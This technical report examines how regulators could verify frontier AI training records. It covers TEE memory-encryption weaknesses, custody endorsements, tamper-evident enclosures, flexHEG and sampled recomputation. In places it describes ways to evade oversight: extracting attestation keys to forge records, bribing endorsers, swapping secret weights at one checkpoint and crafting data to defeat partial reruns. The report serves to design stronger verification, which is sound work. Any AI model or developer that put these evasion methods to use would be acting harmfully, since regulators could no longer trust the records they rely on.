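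TDX's stronger mode, which Intel calls Cryptographic Integrity, has the authentication code but not the counters. The processor calculates the code from the ciphertext, the tweak, the ownership bit and a secret key. It stores the code in the memory module's spare error-correction bits, so the code doesn't reduce the memory available to programs and checking it requires no extra reads. This leaves fewer bits for correcting memory errors. Intel's paper gives the code's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others.

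With 28 bits, a random forgery has a 1 in 2^28 chance of succeeding, or about 1 in 268 million. If every failed guess required a one-minute restart, 2^28 guesses would take about 510 years. At Gueron's one millisecond per guess, they would take about three days. The actual time depends on how TDX responds to a wrong guess. The processor marks the data as invalid and shuts TDX down if the TDX module uses it. If a virtual machine uses the data, the module controls what happens next, so a wrong guess may not require a restart. A correct guess gains an attacker little, and much less than replay would, because altered XTS ciphertext decrypts to scrambled data.

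Simple aliasing cannot replay data in this mode because an attacker who writes through an alias cannot choose the error-correction bits. If the host wrote a virtual machine's old ciphertext back through an alias, the processor would clear the ownership bit because the write came from the host, and the virtual machine's next read would fail. A write from a second virtual machine under the attacker's control would set the ownership bit correctly, but that machine's different key and address would change the code. DDRop avoids the problem by dropping the victim's write, which leaves the old data and its matching code in place.

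The code does not protect against passive reading, because a passive interposer does not alter the data and the ciphertext is still deterministic. In the notes to its security ratings, Intel lists dictionary attacks as a gap in both TDX modes.

### What software can do

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine, so only software changes can help servers already in use. Intel suggests that programs mix fresh random bits into what they write. If half of every 16-byte block is random, the random part should repeat only after about four billion writes, but the data takes up twice the space. Combining the data with a random mask takes about as much space, because the program has to store the mask too.

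That is practical for a few keys but not for a whole training program. AMD's guidance to programmers covers both malicious hypervisors and attackers who monitor the memory bus, and it is similarly aimed at highly sensitive software such as cryptographic code.

Hardening Intel's two signing enclaves would protect the attestation keys but not the keys of other programs. Chuang and colleagues made this point by extracting Secret Network's key from the project's own enclave. A training program that signs a log would need the same hardening, and the regulator would have to check that the approved version included it.

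A program could also try to keep its keys in the processor's registers and never write them to DRAM. On a confidential virtual machine, the host can defeat this by interrupting the program, which makes the processor save the registers to memory. AMD's processors encrypt the saved registers, but an interposer can record that ciphertext too. *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI accelerators in small devices, keeps the key for the model's weights out of DRAM by having a security processor pass it directly to registers in the encryption engine.

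Software cannot easily provide freshness. A program could maintain its own tree of counters, but the root of that tree and the code that checks it would be in the same DRAM the attacker controls.

### New designs and announced processors

Chuang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that encrypting large memories without giving up the older guarantees needs further research. Instead of a counter tree, *YAVIN* (2026) uses a second TEE inside the memory. The processor and the memory agree on keys and exchange authenticated messages, much as two processors do over Intel's link. The processor no longer has to treat memory as untrusted, but the memory chips have to protect secrets from someone who can take them apart. The design is for small devices that do some of their computing in memory, and adapting it to a terabyte server would be a very different task.

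Intel's next processors show no sign of bringing back the tree. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 Clearwater Forest puts 18A in the data center* reports that the latest Xeon 6+, codenamed Clearwater Forest, supports both SGX and TDX. The next Xeon platform, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027. ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports an encryption engine that covers ordinary DDR memory and memory attached over CXL, a newer type of connection, but mentions no replay protection. Diamond Rapids also moves some of the processor's bookkeeping out of the memory's error-correction bits. That might reduce the TDX code's harm to reliability, though Intel has not said so.

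Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture is only now reaching servers. *OpenCCA* (Bertschi, 2026) listed Microsoft's Cobalt 200 for 2026, Nvidia's Vera as likely for the same year, and Fujitsu's Monaka for 2027. *Obelix* (2025), which proposes a software defence against side channels, said it was unclear whether TDX and Arm's design were vulnerable to ciphertext attacks. *TEE.fail* has since shown that TDX is vulnerable, but it did not test Arm's design.

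The most encouraging hint comes from AMD, which planned no mitigation for TEE.fail but now lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its next EPYC generation, codenamed Venice. The list does not describe them, and StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) repeats the phrase without adding detail. The mitigations could include encryption that changes on every write, or they could cover only attacks on the chip itself, such as disturbing its power supply.

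StorageReview expected the first Venice servers in the last quarter of 2026. If the mitigations cover the memory bus, a regulator could require reports from Venice processors. Venice needs a new server platform, so a developer would have to buy new servers before the mitigations could protect its training records.

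## Proof of who controls the machine

Blockchain networks that accept servers from strangers are the closest deployed case to a developer attesting its own training run. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled which operators could join or began to do so. None promised to stay open to anyone with a valid attestation report. The WireTap researchers had recommended that networks require further permission before trusting a new machine.

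The BuilderNet and Unichain networks accept machines only from listed internet addresses. Secret Network, which closed to new machines after WireTap, now lets a server on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where the server is. Any other server must be on a whitelist or be approved by a governance vote. Marlin describes its Oyster network as open to any operator, but only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon signs every attestation.

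All of these checks concern who holds the machine, which an attestation report does not show. A network can reject an operator it doubts and use another, but a regulator checking a particular developer's training run cannot switch to another prover, so it needs better evidence about that developer's machines.

### What a custody endorsement adds

A custody endorsement is a signed statement by some party about who physically controls a given processor. Google's cloud shows why a verifier might want one. Google publishes and signs the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so a customer can check that the right firmware is running. But nothing in the machine's quote comes from Google, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can download this firmware, start it on a TDX server in a basement, and obtain a quote that looks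 just like one from a Google data centre.

Microsoft and Amazon do sign evidence that a machine is in their clouds, each in its own format. Google does so for Confidential Space, a service limited to packaged applications called containers, and in June 2026 it was reportedly working on a way to link TDX quotes to its own servers. A verifier that relied on these services would have to handle each company's format separately, and smaller hosting companies such as OVH offer nothing comparable. Five other schemes are less tied to a single cloud company:

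| Scheme | Who signs | What the signature covers | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for an enrolled cloud company | A key for signing that company's attestation reports | The report's signature leads to that company's key |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The machine's owner or a delegate | A platform identifier and the owner's name | The quote's certificate has the same identifier |
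| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A chip identifier | The report or vendor certificate has the same identifier |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company | The identity key of a security chip in the server | The TDX report names a key belonging to that chip |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Members of an alliance | An entry linking a chip to a location | The chip is in the registry |

### AMD's key for cloud companies

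AMD offers cloud companies the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) as a substitute for the VCEK, the key that normally signs SEV-SNP reports. Sakurai explains that AMD keeps a secret seed for each enrolled company. When the company requests a key for a machine, identified by its chip and firmware version, AMD's key service derives the VLEK from that seed. Once the company installs the VLEK, the processor's firmware signs attestation reports with it. AMD's certificate ties the key to the company, so a verifier who checks the signature also learns which cloud the report came from.

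An attacker who bought an AMD server and put it in a garage could not get a VLEK for it, because AMD issues VLEKs only when an enrolled company requests them. But the company chooses which machines get them, and AMD has to take its word that those machines are in a guarded data centre.

Sakurai doubts that AMD's documentation opens the VLEK scheme to organisations other than cloud companies. On that reading, most AI developers could benefit from VLEK only as tenants. A developer that also ran an enrolled cloud could use it on its own machines, and the certificate would then name the developer. VLEK is also less helpful for counting servers, since the key does not identify the chip that signed the report.

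### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements

Intel's newer scheme uses a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a specific Intel machine belongs to a named owner. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) cites a page about the scheme that Intel updated on 12 December 2025, about six weeks after TEE.fail became public.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies an endorsement that contains the owner's name (preferably an internet domain the owner controls), a period of validity, and a Platform Instance Identity (PIID). A machine generates its PIID when it first starts. The same PIID appears in the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certificate, which accompanies each SGX or TDX quote. The verifier compares the two values byte by byte. If they match, it adds the owner's name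 to the results of its other checks.

This comparison still works if someone steals a PCK from another machine, because the thief cannot change the PIID in the Intel-signed certificate.

Bronk and colleagues call the signer of an endorsement the issuer. The issuer can be the owner or someone acting on the owner's behalf, such as a cloud company's provisioning service, but it is not Intel. Each verifier has to decide in advance which issuers to trust, because the format defines no hierarchy of approved issuers. The verification software must report the owner's name but must not let the name affect whether the endorsement passes. The verifier then decides under its own policy whether to trust that owner.

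Because machines change owners, a factory reset can give a machine a new PIID. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a longer article with the same title as the workshop paper, explains how a cloud company keeps track of its machines after a reset. The company records each processor's permanent identifier in its inventory, and a manifest signed by Intel links the new PIID to the processors in the machine. Neither existing endorsements nor quotes forged under the old identity match the new PIID. A buyer worried that somebody had extracted the PCK from a second-hand server could therefore reset it and endorse only the new identity. This helps a regulator only if the buyer does not then extract the new key.

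The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. An issuer can revoke its signing certificate, but that cancels every endorsement under it. Intel's software gives each endorsement a default lifetime of five years. If a data centre sold a server after two years without resetting it, the buyer would have evidence for another three years that the server still belonged to the data centre. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and a reset whenever ownership changes.

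Accounts of the software disagree because Intel released it in stages. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, on Intel's support forum, Benny_Intel announced a first version that could only extract the identifiers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported in June 2026 that the tooling had not shipped. By 23 July, Bronk and colleagues had listed two open-source tools from Intel, one that builds and signs endorsements and another that matches them to quotes. In September, Sakurai wrote that Intel ships POE as part of DCAP, its attestation software.

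Owners still have to distribute the endorsements separately from the quotes, though Intel has described a later version that would combine them. The format is a draft that expires in January 2027 unless its authors renew it. As of December 2026, no hosting company appears to have announced endorsements for its servers.

### TEE Anchor

Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposed TEE Anchor in September 2026 to do much the same for several vendors' hardware. It uses identifiers that already exist in SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's design. An administrator checks the vendor's signature, then takes the identifier from an attestation report or a vendor certificate. The organisation signs a certificate for that identifier. A verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares its identifier with the one the organisation certified.

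Suppose an attacker wants to pass off a server in a garage as a bank's. The bank's certificates are public, so the attacker can download one and present it with an attestation report from the garage server. The verifier rejects the pair because the report traces to the garage server's chip, while the certificate names the bank's chip. Sakurai notes that a stolen attestation key does not get around this check, because the vendor's certificates tie the key to the chip it came from. The bank could certify the attestation key instead of the chip, but that key changes with security updates, so every update would require a new certificate.

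In tests on rented cloud servers, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for TDX and 5.5 for SGX. Checking 1,000 servers one after another would add about five seconds, a negligible delay for a training record. The organisation can also revoke a single machine's certificate without waiting for the chip vendor, an advantage over POE's current format.

Sakurai suggests a factory reset when a machine arrives, in case somebody can already forge its reports, and lists resettable identifiers as future work. The prototype is public, but Sakurai reports no deployment. The Arm part of the test used an emulator because Arm hardware was not yet available.

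### Evidence from a second chip

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) relies on a different piece of hardware. Its name comes from *TEE engineering Part 1*, a June 2024 post on Flashbots' forum, which also suggested a simple way to locate an enclave: have it contact a cloud company's web server and time the reply. A fast enough reply would mean both were in the same data centre. After TEE.fail this would not be enough, because an attacker who can forge a quote can also put a false time in it.

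Rezabek and colleagues instead tie the TDX report to the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can be a physical chip or one that the host software simulates. In either case, the design assumes that the cloud company has issued a certificate for the TPM's identity key. The check has four steps:

1. The TPM records hashes of the software that starts the machine.
2. It creates a signing key, which its identity key vouches for.
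3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the public half of that signing key into its TDX report.
4. The verifier sends fresh random numbers and gets signed answers from both TDX and the TPM. It checks that the TDX report names the right TPM key, that the cloud company's certificate covers the TPM, and that the two records of how the virtual machine started agree.

The design is meant to detect an attacker who runs the virtual machine at home but presents TPM evidence from a rented cloud server. The virtual machine's report would identify the TPM at home, so the cloud server's TPM evidence would not match.

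This reasoning assumes that the attacker cannot rewrite the TDX report. Someone with an extracted PCK could, in principle, forge a report that names the rented server's TPM. Flashbots says the threat model treats the processor's hardware as a trusted source of attestation evidence, which excludes this case. To guard against stolen PCKs, a verifier would also have to check the processor's identifier against a list from the cloud company. In that respect, POE and TEE Anchor address TEE.fail more directly.

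When DCEA is used on a bare-metal server, where the tenant runs the host software, the TPM's signing key works only if the machine started with approved host software. This gives the verifier evidence about the hypervisor, which POE does not cover, and could help against attacks that modify the hypervisor without touching the hardware.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on bare-metal TDX servers in Google's cloud. It requires a cloud provider that gives tenants access to the TPM and supports Intel's technology for measuring the host software, and not every provider offers both. It does not yet work on AMD hardware, because SEV-SNP lacks TDX's extra registers. Sakurai cites reply times of about 300 milliseconds for a simulated TPM and 550 for a physical one. Both are much slower than TEE Anchor, but the TPMs in a cluster can all work at the same time.

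### Human witnesses

The Proof of Cloud Alliance governs and maintains a shared public registry that links hardware identities to physical locations, according to zkVerify (2025), which joined the alliance. The machine's holder is not the only endorser, and the registry is meant to prove where a computation happened without requiring trust in any single party.

To add a machine, members have to collect evidence of where it is. Sakurai says this evidence could include visits by members, tamper-evident radio tags and DCEA, and that each new entry needs a majority vote. The verifier looks up the chip's identifier in the registry and checks that the alliance has not revoked it.

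*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found in June 2026 that only the first of three planned levels was working. At that level, people confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. The second level would add TPM evidence, and the third would add continuous monitoring. The registry had no public search interface. The essay also expresses doubt that checking each processor in person can scale, since a cluster of 1,000 servers with two processors each would need 2,000 checks.

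Having a witness visit the servers would be a lot of work for a blockchain network but a small expense for a regulator overseeing a frontier training run. The main difficulty is timing, because the owner can open a server the day after a witness confirms which room it is in. If the regulator doubts the owner, the visit proves little about the rest of the training run.

### Why the endorser must have nothing to gain

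These schemes assume that the endorser guards the machine and has no reason to attack it. Sakurai states the first assumption explicitly. TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out. The endorser's records must also be accurate. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe proof of cloud as a snapshot of the provider's inventory, and warn that a dishonest data centre could let someone remove an endorsed machine from the building while its endorsement remained valid.

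Rezabek and colleagues rest the second part on the cloud company's fear for its reputation. If G is the gain from cheating, p the chance of exposure and L the loss if exposed, cheating pays when

G > p × L

Suppose exposure would cost a cloud company $100 billion in lost business, and the chance of exposure is 5%. The expected loss is $5 billion, more than the company could hope to earn by stealing most tenants' data.

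A false training record would change both sides of the comparison, because the cloud company would be helping a customer deceive a regulator instead of attacking a customer. If the fraud were discovered, the company's other customers would learn that it was willing to open servers and sign false statements, but the fraud would not have exposed their data, so fewer of them might leave. The customer involved would be complicit and have no reason to complain. Both L and p would therefore be lower than in the case Rezabek and colleagues had in mind.

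### Training in three different places

How much a custody endorsement adds to a training record depends on who signs it. Suppose the developer with 1,000 servers in the earlier example would gain $40 billion in value from a false record. The amounts here are invented for illustration.

When the developer rents servers from an independent cloud company, the company signs a POE for each one. The interposer attacks require both physical access and control of the host, and the developer has neither if the company also runs the host software. On bare-metal servers, the developer controls the host software but cannot reach the memory slots, so it still cannot carry out the interposer attacks. It could still use the software-only attack on third-generation EPYC processors, so the regulator should refuse reports from those processors.

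An independent cloud company could still gain from a false record by keeping a large customer. If the contract brings in $1 billion in profit, the company would expect to lose money by helping the developer cheat, because the expected loss from exposure is $5 billion. But if the chance of exposure were 0.5% instead of 5%, the expected loss would fall to $500 million, and cheating would be profitable. A regulator could raise the chance of exposure, p, by auditing the cloud company's maintenance records, or raise the loss if exposed, L, by setting a large fine for false endorsements.

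The developer might also bribe a technician, which the endorsement does not rule out. But the technician would have to attack many servers without the employer noticing, whereas a developer with the servers in its own building could schedule the attacks openly.

Suppose the cloud company owns 20% of the developer. The technical arrangement and every signature are the same, but the company's share of the $40 billion is $8 billion. With the $1 billion from the contract, it would gain $9 billion by cheating, against an expected loss of $5 billion, so cheating would be profitable.

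Such stakes are common in AI. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. These investments weaken the argument that a cloud company is a disinterested third party, though they do not mean the companies would sign a false endorsement. A POE would correctly name Microsoft or Amazon but would not mention the investment, so the regulator would have to find out about it elsewhere. Google also trains its own models in its own data centres, so an endorsement from Google for one of those runs would belong to the next case.

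Intel's tools and TEE Anchor would both let the developer endorse the servers in its own data centre. Suppose it signs 1,000 endorsements identifying itself as the machines' owner, then extracts their keys and forges the training record. The identifiers match, the signatures are valid, and the regulator's software correctly reports the developer as the owner. But the regulator already knew who owned the machines and wanted to know whether the owner had tampered with them. The endorsements can't show this because they rely on the word of the developer, the party the regulator is trying to check.

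TEE Anchor excludes the organisation's own staff from the attackers it considers. This is reasonable for a bank that wants to show customers they have reached its own servers. In a self-attested training record, the organisation is also the possible attacker, so this exclusion leaves out the most important threat.

Self-signed endorsements still have a modest use. They commit the developer to a list of machines, which makes it harder to add reports from undeclared servers later. They also stop an outsider who has stolen another server's key from submitting reports in the developer's name.

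In an intermediate arrangement, the developer owns the servers but keeps them in someone else's building. The useful endorser is then the building's operator, provided the operator controls who can open the machines. Intel's format does not describe this arrangement well. Bronk and colleagues define the owner as the entity that controls the platform, and allow only one claim about the owner, its name. A regulator could ask the building's operator to issue the endorsement, but would need a separate agreement about locks, visits and maintenance, because an endorsement has no field for them.

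In all of these arrangements, a custody endorsement covers only the machines the developer has declared. An independent cloud could tell the regulator about other servers the developer rented from it, but not about servers in another company's cloud.

### Returning trust to a few cloud companies

Confidential computing was supposed to reduce the need to trust cloud companies, but these schemes seem to bring it back. A reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked whether its message was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" (GCE is Google's virtual machine rental service.) The reader thought the essay contradicted itself, because its first half describes how cloud companies could betray their users and its second half recommends relying on those companies' endorsements.

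The author replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has the physical machine, and that keeping machines away from attackers is what a cloud company does. The author accepted that this concentrates trust in a few companies, but hopes POE will let many smaller hosting companies sign endorsements too. Flashbots makes the related point that every cloud user already relies on the data centre not to attack the hardware. An endorsement names the company users rely on, so they can decide whether it deserves their trust and hold it responsible if it does not.

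This is a good answer for ordinary cloud customers, who gain information without taking on a new risk. It is less complete for a regulator that has been relying on the chip vendor's signature. On Intel servers, a cloud company willing to open its machines could extract their PCKs and forge the entire record. The company's endorsement may contain only an identifier and a name, but the regulator would also be relying on that endorsement for the claims about code, data and checkpoints. With attestation, the company would still have to tamper with hardware to help the developer cheat.

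With more endorsers, it would be easier to find one with no stake in the developer, but a small hosting company may also have less to lose. If it had $100 million of business at risk and a 5% chance of exposure, its expected loss would be only $5 million. Most small hosts also don't own enough hardware for large training runs. The realistic endorsers for a frontier model may be a handful of large companies, several of which have invested in AI developers or train models themselves.

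The essay acknowledges that the schemes do not solve the problem of government pressure. It mainly discusses governments that secretly demand users' data, and notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and bar the recipient from disclosing the demand. Under a treaty on AI training, a government might instead order a cloud company to endorse a false record. The company's reputation would then offer little protection, because the company would not be choosing freely and its government could help keep the secret. A foreign inspectorate would probably want an endorser outside the inspected state's control, or some way to examine the machines itself.

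## Inspection, sealed hardware and recomputation

Inspectors who could enter the developer's data centre would not have to rely on a custody endorsement, because they could open the servers themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware by how close they are to use, and physical inspection is the only verification method it rates as fully deployable today. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot cover a site continuously.

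Extracting a signing key takes minutes, so a developer can do it between visits. If 20 of 1,000 servers contain an interposer on the day of a surprise visit and inspectors open 100 at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the developer removed the interposers a week earlier, inspectors will find none, but the developer will still have the keys. Surprise visits work better against active interposers, which have to stay in place while they alter memory.

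To rule out key theft, inspectors need evidence for the whole period from when a server generates its keys to the last report it signs. They would have to check the memory slots for extra boards and replace the memory modules with their own, since a modified module could act as an interposer. An Intel server would then need a factory reset in front of them, in case the owner had already extracted its key.

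*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar sequence for whole data centres. Both sides inspect the hardware, then monitor it with cameras and electromagnetic or acoustic sensors. The machines could also answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so that the owner could not take one offline unnoticed. But an owner that had already copied the key could answer from another computer.

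### Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure shows damage if somebody opens it. The simplest kind is a seal across a server's lid. A tamper-responding enclosure detects the opening and reacts, for example by erasing keys. Petrie and Aarne describe one detection method, in which a fine conductive track runs through the walls and a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody drills through the track. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off.

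The enclosure can also work without a battery if it derives a secret key from the exact electrical properties of the track. Cutting the track then destroys the key, but deriving the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks.

On an Intel server, the enclosure would have to disable the processor, not just erase keys from memory, because the server can derive its Provisioning Certification Key again after a restart. To disable AI chips, Petrie and Aarne list a capacitor that sends a destructive surge through the chip, microscopic one-way fuses inside it, and a layer of nanothermite that burns it.

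The size of the enclosure matters too. Sealing the processor alone would leave the memory bus exposed to an interposer. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures from a single chip up to an entire data centre:

| Enclosure around | Protects the server's memory bus | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | No | Has to be thin and conduct heat well |
| One server | Yes | Cooling has to pass through the walls |
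| One rack | Yes | Frequent repairs, and one breach exposes many GPUs |
| A room or building | Yes | Staff have to go in and out |

Cooling is a serious obstacle because a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool, or moving heat through the wall with a liquid heat exchanger.

Repairs are the other obstacle to keeping hardware sealed. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, a server with eight would have a 34% chance of needing repair within the year, and a rack with 72 would have a 98% chance. Unless an inspector is present each time the enclosure is opened, there will be a gap in the evidence. Spare GPUs inside the enclosure could postpone the need to open it.

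Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and that the adapted versions could be deployed in one to three years. By this estimate, tamper evidence is one of the options that need the least development work.

### Nuclear safeguards and the tamper-proof ideal

The strictest standard would be hardware that nobody can open without destroying its secrets. Some small cryptographic devices come close. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices, and knew of no public break of any. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

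*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a lower standard, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hardware should make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and other private groups, and it should ensure that a state's attacks on its own chips leave evidence inspectors can find later. According to the paper, companies will mostly attack software and firmware. States can probe or edit a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive.

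That reasoning holds for attacks inside the chip, but TEE.fail made attacks on the memory bus cheap enough for a company to repeat on every server. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because inspectors can detect stolen uranium by weighing the stock again, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a key.

Even so, tamper evidence works well for verifying a record of past training. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for claims about past computing, and think a tamper response is needed only to guarantee what a machine will do in future. A regulator that finds a broken seal can reject that server's reports.

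The number of servers also helps the regulator if an attacker has to open them all. If a skilled team could open and reseal a server without a trace 99% of the time, its chance of doing so on all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. But if forging the reports of 20 servers were enough, its chance would be about 82%.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In their April 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne doubted that TEE software could do this job by itself. They wrote that it would be fairly quick to introduce but probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. They thought it might still be adequate for domestic regulation, where a company would have trouble hiding a major effort to attack the hardware. Six months later, TEE.fail weakened that argument by showing that an attack could require only a small effort.

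Their alternative, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), puts a second processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip's work, checks it against an agreed rule and signs a certificate that reveals only whether the work complied. It can be small and simple enough for outsiders to examine its full design, which chipmakers would not allow for a GPU.

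The guarantee processor should preferably sit on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip, for example in the network card. There it can detect which machines are working together and recompute random parts of the work. To keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need about 0.5% as much computing power as the whole chip.

Several parts of this are unproven. A guarantee processor in the network card would read the AI chip's memory through other components, and a sophisticated owner might feed it false data. Nobody has developed a way to describe a large training run so that the guarantee processors can check it automatically. The design depends on the enclosure, since an owner who got inside could attack the guarantee processor's key as well.

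Petrie and Aarne estimated that a first working version of flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. They expected deployment in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing servers. If chipmakers had to build it into their products, the new chips might take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed flexHEG as needing research and development in April 2026.

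Rival states would also have to trust whoever made the enclosures. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs, or having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips. International staff would oversee the factories and examine a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a manufacturer compromised 1,000 devices, a sample taken at that rate would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

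Harack and colleagues are more cautious about such testing. Every known way to image an advanced chip completely destroys it, and nobody can prove that another chip is identical to it. Sampling can therefore expose a large batch of altered chips but may miss a small number of them.

### Rerunning a random sample of segments

Sealed hardware makes a machine's reports more credible. Recomputation avoids the need for those reports, because the regulator repeats part of the training elsewhere and compares the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces the idea to proof-of-learning, a method by Jia and colleagues that Shavit later adapted for regulation. Applied to a training record, it would work as follows:

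1. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and immediately sends the regulator its hash, along with hashes of the code and of the data used since the previous checkpoint.
2. After the run, the regulator picks random segments, each covering the training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. The developer loads the first checkpoint, the code and the data for each chosen segment into a cluster that the regulator trusts. The cluster checks them against the hashes.
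4. The cluster repeats the segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The regulator must receive the hashes before it chooses. Otherwise the developer could prepare honest versions of the chosen segments and nothing else.

If a share p of the segments is false and the regulator reruns n of them, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of the segments are false and the verifier reruns 100, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This assumes that the sample is a small part of the run and that rerunning a false segment always exposes it.

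| Segments rerun | 2% false | 1% false | 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The odds depend on the number of segments rerun, not on the length of the training run, so checking a very large model need not take many more reruns than checking a small one.

A developer might need to falsify only one segment of a training run. It could train a secret model and substitute its weights at a single checkpoint, leaving the segments before and after the swap genuine. In a run of 10,000 segments, a random sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including the false one. The regulator could improve its odds by also rerunning the segments in which the weights changed most. The developer might then blend in the secret weights gradually, but spreading the change over 200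 segments would raise the random sample's chance of including a false segment to 87%.

Recomputation requires a modest amount of computing. If 1,000 servers train a model for 100 days, each of the 10,000 segments takes about 14 minutes. Rerunning 100 of them repeats 1% of the work, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 50 similar servers for about 20 days. Storage may be a bigger burden, because at two terabytes per checkpoint, the developer would have to keep 20 petabytes until the regulator had chosen which segments to rerun.

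A successful rerun supports the claims about code, data and checkpoints even if the owner has extracted every key from the hardware, but it does not show which machines did the original work. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data designed to defeat a partial rerun. For example, a developer might construct training data that pushes the weights towards a secret model while every training step passes verification.

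The trusted cluster does not exist yet either. Both sides would have to trust it because it would hold the developer's weights, code and data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, and whose contents neither can read. They list a realistic plan for such a centre among the research still needed.

### Rounding differences between reruns

An honest rerun may not give exactly the same weights, because computers round after each step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, since it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101.

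GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies with the hardware, the software and the way the work is divided. The order affects rounding, so repeating the same computation can give slightly different results. Even a tiny difference changes a checkpoint's hash, so an honest developer could fail the comparison. Small differences can also grow as training continues.

The regulator could accept results that are close enough, but a dishonest developer could hide changes within the tolerance. Alternatively, the regulator could reproduce the original order exactly. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, lists what the developer would have to record when running a model: the type of GPU, the exact weights, the division of work between GPUs, the software versions and the batch size (how many inputs the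 GPUs process together). The developer would also have to avoid operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

Cankaya used this information to reproduce the rounding of a four-billion-parameter model in software. The demonstration covered running a finished model, but training adds calculations whose order the developer would have to control.

Speed is another problem. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computing as using the real one. At that rate, emulating 1% of a training run would take 100 times as much computing as the run itself. Cankaya's program reproduces only the order of the arithmetic and may need less computing, but its speed at this scale is unknown. For now, a regulator would probably have to rerun segments on the same type of GPU that the developer used, and might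 not trust the GPU's manufacturer.

### MIRI's design without a mutually trusted chip

Cankaya's draft describes a complete system that avoids this problem. It assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all of its companies, and that the verifier is a rival government that wants to steal their secrets. The system doesn't need any chip that both sides trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya says they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

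The system starts with guards or sensors that monitor the perimeter of the premises, the people who enter and the devices they touch. They also monitor the cabling of the verifier's equipment and look for unusual radio or acoustic signals from the servers. Inspectors check a random sample of the remaining hardware.

All traffic between a group of servers and the outside passes through optical fibres. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy to the verifier's network tap. The tap hashes the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building. The developer keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it exactly.

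The developer might worry that the tap is leaking secrets, so another splitter gives the developer a copy of the tap's output to compare with its own hashes. The tap could still hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the developer converts the signal to electricity and back to light, then forwards it at a time the developer chooses. The verifier receives a copy of the forwarded signal and can check that the developer has not altered the hashes.

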